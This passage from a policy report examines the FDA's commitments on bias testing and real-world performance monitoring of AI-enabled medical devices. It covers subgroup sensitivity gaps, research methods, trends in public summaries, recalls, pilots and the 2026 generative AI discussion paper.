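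Lui and Wang doubt that just adding more technical fields to the summaries would help. They suspect that a dense document can look complete while making it hard to see who might be harmed, a hypothesis they have not tested on readers. They want each summary to state which groups of patients the manufacturer studied, which it studied too little and which it left out, and to explain what differences in error rates mean for care. To protect trade secrets, manufacturers could give ranges or combined figures, as long as they kept the information clinicians need to interpret the results safely.

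## Methods against bias and monitoring in use

The FDA promised to support research and pilots on bias and monitoring, but did not specify a finished product. It is therefore fair to judge these commitments by whether manufacturers, hospitals and reviewers got anything they can use.

### How an accurate device can fail one group

Suppose a company has a program that flags melanomas in photographs of moles, and tests it on 1,000 patients who have the disease:

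| Patients with melanoma | Number | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Darker skin | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 915 | 91.5% |

The company can truthfully say that its program catches 91.5% of melanomas. The program misses four out of ten melanomas in patients with darker skin, but these patients make up only a tenth of the test group and barely affect the total. If half of a clinic's melanoma patients have darker skin, the same program would catch only 77.5% of melanomas there. Bias and robustness (how well an algorithm copes with new conditions) are therefore closely related, and the FDA put them under one heading.

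Reporting results by subgroup exposes such a gap only if the subgroup is big enough. Lin, Jain and colleagues found in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that the median sample was 300 patients, among devices whose public summaries gave a figure. If a third of those 300 have the disease, and a tenth of the sick patients belong to a subgroup, only ten patients in that subgroup have the disease. A program that detects it in eight of the ten could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

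### Two methods

Two methods illustrate what the research promised in the action plan can produce. One came from the FDA's device laboratory and the other from a collaboration with the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), a partner named in the plan.

The laboratory makes up for the shortage of patients by simulating them. In *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography AI*, Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023) at the FDA built computer models of breasts at four levels of density, some containing a mass. They then simulated X-rays of each breast at several doses. Because they had built the breasts, they knew which images contained a mass. They ran a detection model on the images and compared its accuracy across the groups. Accuracy fell as breast density rose and improved when the masses were denser, as the researchers expected.

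With this method, a developer can test its software on as many simulated dense breasts as it wants. But simulated patients differ only in ways the programmers thought of. Simulated photographs would lack the ruler that appeared beside every melanoma in the FDA's example unless someone decided to include it.

The other method deals with performance drift. Feng, who had earlier simulated bio-creep, developed it with colleagues at UCSF and the FDA in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (2022). It starts with a fixed model that gives each patient a risk score. As patients' outcomes come in, the method updates a simple statistical formula that corrects the score, for instance by lowering it if the model has begun to overestimate risk. The formula makes large corrections only when there is enough evidence for them, so a few unusual patients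 have little effect. A second version allows for the right correction to change over time.

Both versions did better than the unchanged model in simulations and in a study of the risk of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers also proved a limit on how much worse the corrected model could do, on average, than the unchanged one. That guarantee does not protect every group, because an average can hide a failure in one group, as it did in the melanoma example.

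Both papers test research models, not products on the market. They are evidence that FDA scientists and their partners produced methods, but not that manufacturers now test their devices differently. The public summaries give indirect evidence of whether manufacturers do.

### Before and after 2021

Lin and colleagues examined the summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA authorized between September 1995 and July 2023. In November 2024 they also looked up each device in the FDA's adverse event and recall databases.

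| | Before 2021 (437 devices) | From 2021 (254 devices) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary reports results for separate groups of patients | 11 (2.5%) | 49 (19.3%) |
| Summary reports a safety assessment | 161 (36.8%) | 34 (13.4%) |
| Summary reports measures of efficacy | 104 (23.8%) | 91 (35.8%) |
| FDA received adverse event reports | 31 (7.1%) | 5 (2.0%) |

The share of devices whose summaries gave subgroup results rose from about one in 40 to almost one in five. Of the 60 summaries with such results, 49 gave them by sex and 37 by age, but only 17 by race or ethnicity and one by skin tone. Outsiders would still have little chance of spotting a failure like the one in the melanoma example. The count includes any summary with results by group, whether or not the device worked equally well for each.

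The timing fits the action plan but does not show that the plan caused the change. Manufacturers of devices authorized early in 2021 had probably filed their submissions before the FDA published it. The plan did not require testing for bias, and researchers and journalists were giving the subject more attention in the same years. A comparison of two long periods also cannot distinguish a jump in 2021 from a steady rise that began earlier, though yearly counts would help.

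The fall in reported safety assessments is harder to explain. The mix of products may have changed. Some of the assessments that Lin and colleagues quote covered electrical safety or materials that touch the patient, which makers of software-only products have no reason to test. Manufacturers may also have disclosed less.

The FDA had received 489 adverse event reports about 36 of the 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices a total of 113 times, according to the paper's results section (111 recalls of 39 devices, according to its discussion section). Software problems accounted for 85 of the recalls, and 26 involved harm to patients. One device accounted for 27 of the recalls.

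Older devices would have more reports even if all the devices were equally reliable, because they have been available for longer. The table therefore does not show that newer devices are safer. When the researchers checked the databases, a device authorized in July 2023 had been available for about 15 months, while devices from before 2021 had been available for almost four years or more, and the oldest for 29. A fairer comparison would count only events in the first 15 months after each authorization and account for how many hospitals used each device.

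The databases also record some failures better than others. The recalls include a weak battery, grease that left marks on head scans, and images that could appear flipped. Only one of the examples in the paper expressly mentions low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment. A battery failure is obvious, but if a program goes from catching 90% of strokes to 80%, each additional miss looks like an isolated error. The American Hospital Association (AHA) complained that the reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but no details specific to AI, according to *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, a news report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

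### What the pilots were meant to deliver

The monitoring pilots were supposed to inform the FDA's framework for performance data and show which measures matter most, what thresholds to set and how to get feedback from users.

On September 30, 2025, the FDA published a *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on measuring how AI devices perform in the real world. The agency said the request built on a November 2024 advisory committee meeting. It asked the public which measures they used and what should trigger a closer look. It did not mention any pilot under the action plan, or any measure or threshold that had come from one. Nearly five years after the plan, the FDA was still collecting material for the framework.

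The FDA had also explored monitoring after sale through its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which it began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple and Roche. Under Pre-Cert, the FDA would assess the company as well as its products. A company with a strong record of quality would get a lighter review before sale and would monitor its software afterward. The FDA says its 2019 discussion paper relied on the same approach of overseeing an organization throughout a product's life. In September 2022, the agency ended the pilot and reported that it could not put the approach into practice under its existing legal powers. Pre-Cert does not count as keeping the action plan's fifth commitment, because it covered medical software in general and began before the plan. Its outcome suggests that voluntary pilots can achieve only a limited amount unless Congress gives the FDA new powers.

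The FDA announced the other program, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), in December 2025. As part of a Medicare payment experiment, selected manufacturers may supply certain digital devices for chronic conditions before authorization while they collect real-world data and report it to the FDA. This monitoring pilot could produce useful measures. But its main purpose is to give patients earlier access, devices do not need to use AI to qualify, and it was not designed to detect when an authorized algorithm gets worse. TEMPO is better seen as a possible source of evidence for the promised framework than as a late version of it.

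### The questions still open in 2025

Many of the FDA's questions in 2025 resembled those that commenters had put to the agency before the action plan:

| Commenters, before 2021 | The FDA, in 2025 |
|---|---|
| What reference data should manufacturers use to measure performance in the field? | What measures and data sources do you use, and how do you deal with poor or incomplete data? |
| How can anyone validate and test the algorithms and the claims about them? | What tools do you use to monitor devices, and how do you define a loss of performance? |
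| How can feedback from users go into training and evaluation? | Which methods have worked best for bringing user feedback and clinical outcomes into updates? |
| How much of the oversight should each party do? | No direct question, though the FDA asked how to balance expert review against automated monitoring |
| How much data should the FDA receive, and how often? | No question |

The FDA had good reason to ask the people who run these systems. It wanted to hear about methods already working at scale in clinics, and hospitals and manufacturers know more about those than it does. But the last two questions in the table are about duties, and only the FDA or Congress can settle them. Commenters can offer opinions, but the FDA did not ask about these questions directly.

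The FDA received more than 100 comments, and many discussed duties anyway. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported that commenters' views depended largely on who would have to do the work. Device companies wanted the FDA to rely on existing rules. Hospitals and surgeons supported monitoring but wanted manufacturers to do it. Patients called for openness about when AI affects their care and when a model changes. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wanted evaluations to include harms that the usual measures rarely capture, such as extra appointments, delays and distress.

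### Generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA returned to the subject of monitoring in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. Devices based on generative AI, which produces new text or images, are harder to monitor than the mole program. They may accept almost any input and give different answers to similar questions. Many also run on a general-purpose model from another company, which may update the model without involving the device maker.

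Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law-firm note, describes the options the FDA wants comments on. A manufacturer could repeat its original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, or watch for signs of drift. It could also use a second AI system to monitor the first, although someone would then have to evaluate the second system too.

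The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward. This is attractive because no test before sale can cover every conversation a chatbot might have. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has offered a similar exchange before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to use it. The agency has good reason to be reluctant here, because it has not yet settled the measures or thresholds for the monitoring it would rely on, and patients would bear the risk if that monitoring failed.

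This time the FDA asked who should be responsible for monitoring. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's paper gives manufacturers the main responsibility, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and insurers. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes in another company's model that could affect their device.

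The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that groups representing doctors and hospitals again wanted developers held responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, accepted controls after sale but wanted them to increase gradually with risk. It warned that otherwise a small difference in how the FDA classifies a device could lead to very different duties, and companies would design products around the boundary.

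### Who should do the monitoring

One argument for leaving monitoring to manufacturers is that they already have relevant duties. In 2025 comments quoted by RAPS, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) noted that the quality system regulation requires companies to collect feedback, handle complaints, control defective products and make improvements. AdvaMed, another trade group, argued that extra rules could duplicate these duties without making patients safer. Another argument is that devices differ too much for a single measure, such as sensitivity, to suit them all.

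MDMA's further suggestion that locked algorithms may need no monitoring after sale is the weakest part of the industry's case. The mole program was locked, and its sensitivity still fell from 91.5% to 77.5% when it was used on different patients. The FDA lists changes in patients, clinical practice and data among the causes of drift. Lenz notes that the existing quality system regulation requires a manufacturer to verify a device again when its design changes, but drift can occur without a design change.

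Hospitals are closer to the patients, but the AHA says that some, particularly small rural ones, lack the staff to monitor AI. Even a large hospital may have too few cases. It might see only three melanomas a year in patients with darker skin, and could learn little if the program missed one. A hundred such hospitals would see 300, enough to show a problem if the program were missing 40% of them. Somebody has to combine the hospitals' results, which requires both the program's output and each patient's eventual diagnosis. The manufacturer may have the output, but the diagnosis is usually in hospital records.

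The main argument for requiring reports to the FDA is that the agency could combine the results. With regular reports in a common format, it could compare similar products and warn hospitals. A manufacturer could also combine results, but it has a commercial reason not to look very hard for failures and could not see competitors' results. However, reporting would be expensive, especially for small companies, and poorly chosen measures could give false reassurance. Supporters and opponents agree that the amount of monitoring should depend on risk. The AHA proposed a range from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, with the focus on devices that diagnose or treat disease. The two sides disagree about whether any monitoring or reporting should be compulsory and who should pay for it.

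The law already allows the FDA to require some of this information. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause them if they recurred. Under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency can order surveillance of certain moderate- and high-risk devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. It can also make surveillance a condition of approval for a PMA device, or include it in the special controls for a type of moderate-risk device. For devices with a PCCP, the agency also has the notification power in section 515C.

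These powers cover particular devices or events, and none creates a general duty to send the FDA regular accuracy figures for every AI product. The January 2025 draft guidance would not create one either. In comments quoted by RAPS, one group complained that the draft "encourages, but does not require, post-market monitoring". Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal authority for its 2026 ideas about monitoring after sale. The agency had raised the same doubt about performance reporting in 2019, and in the 2026 paper it expressly set aside the question of authority.
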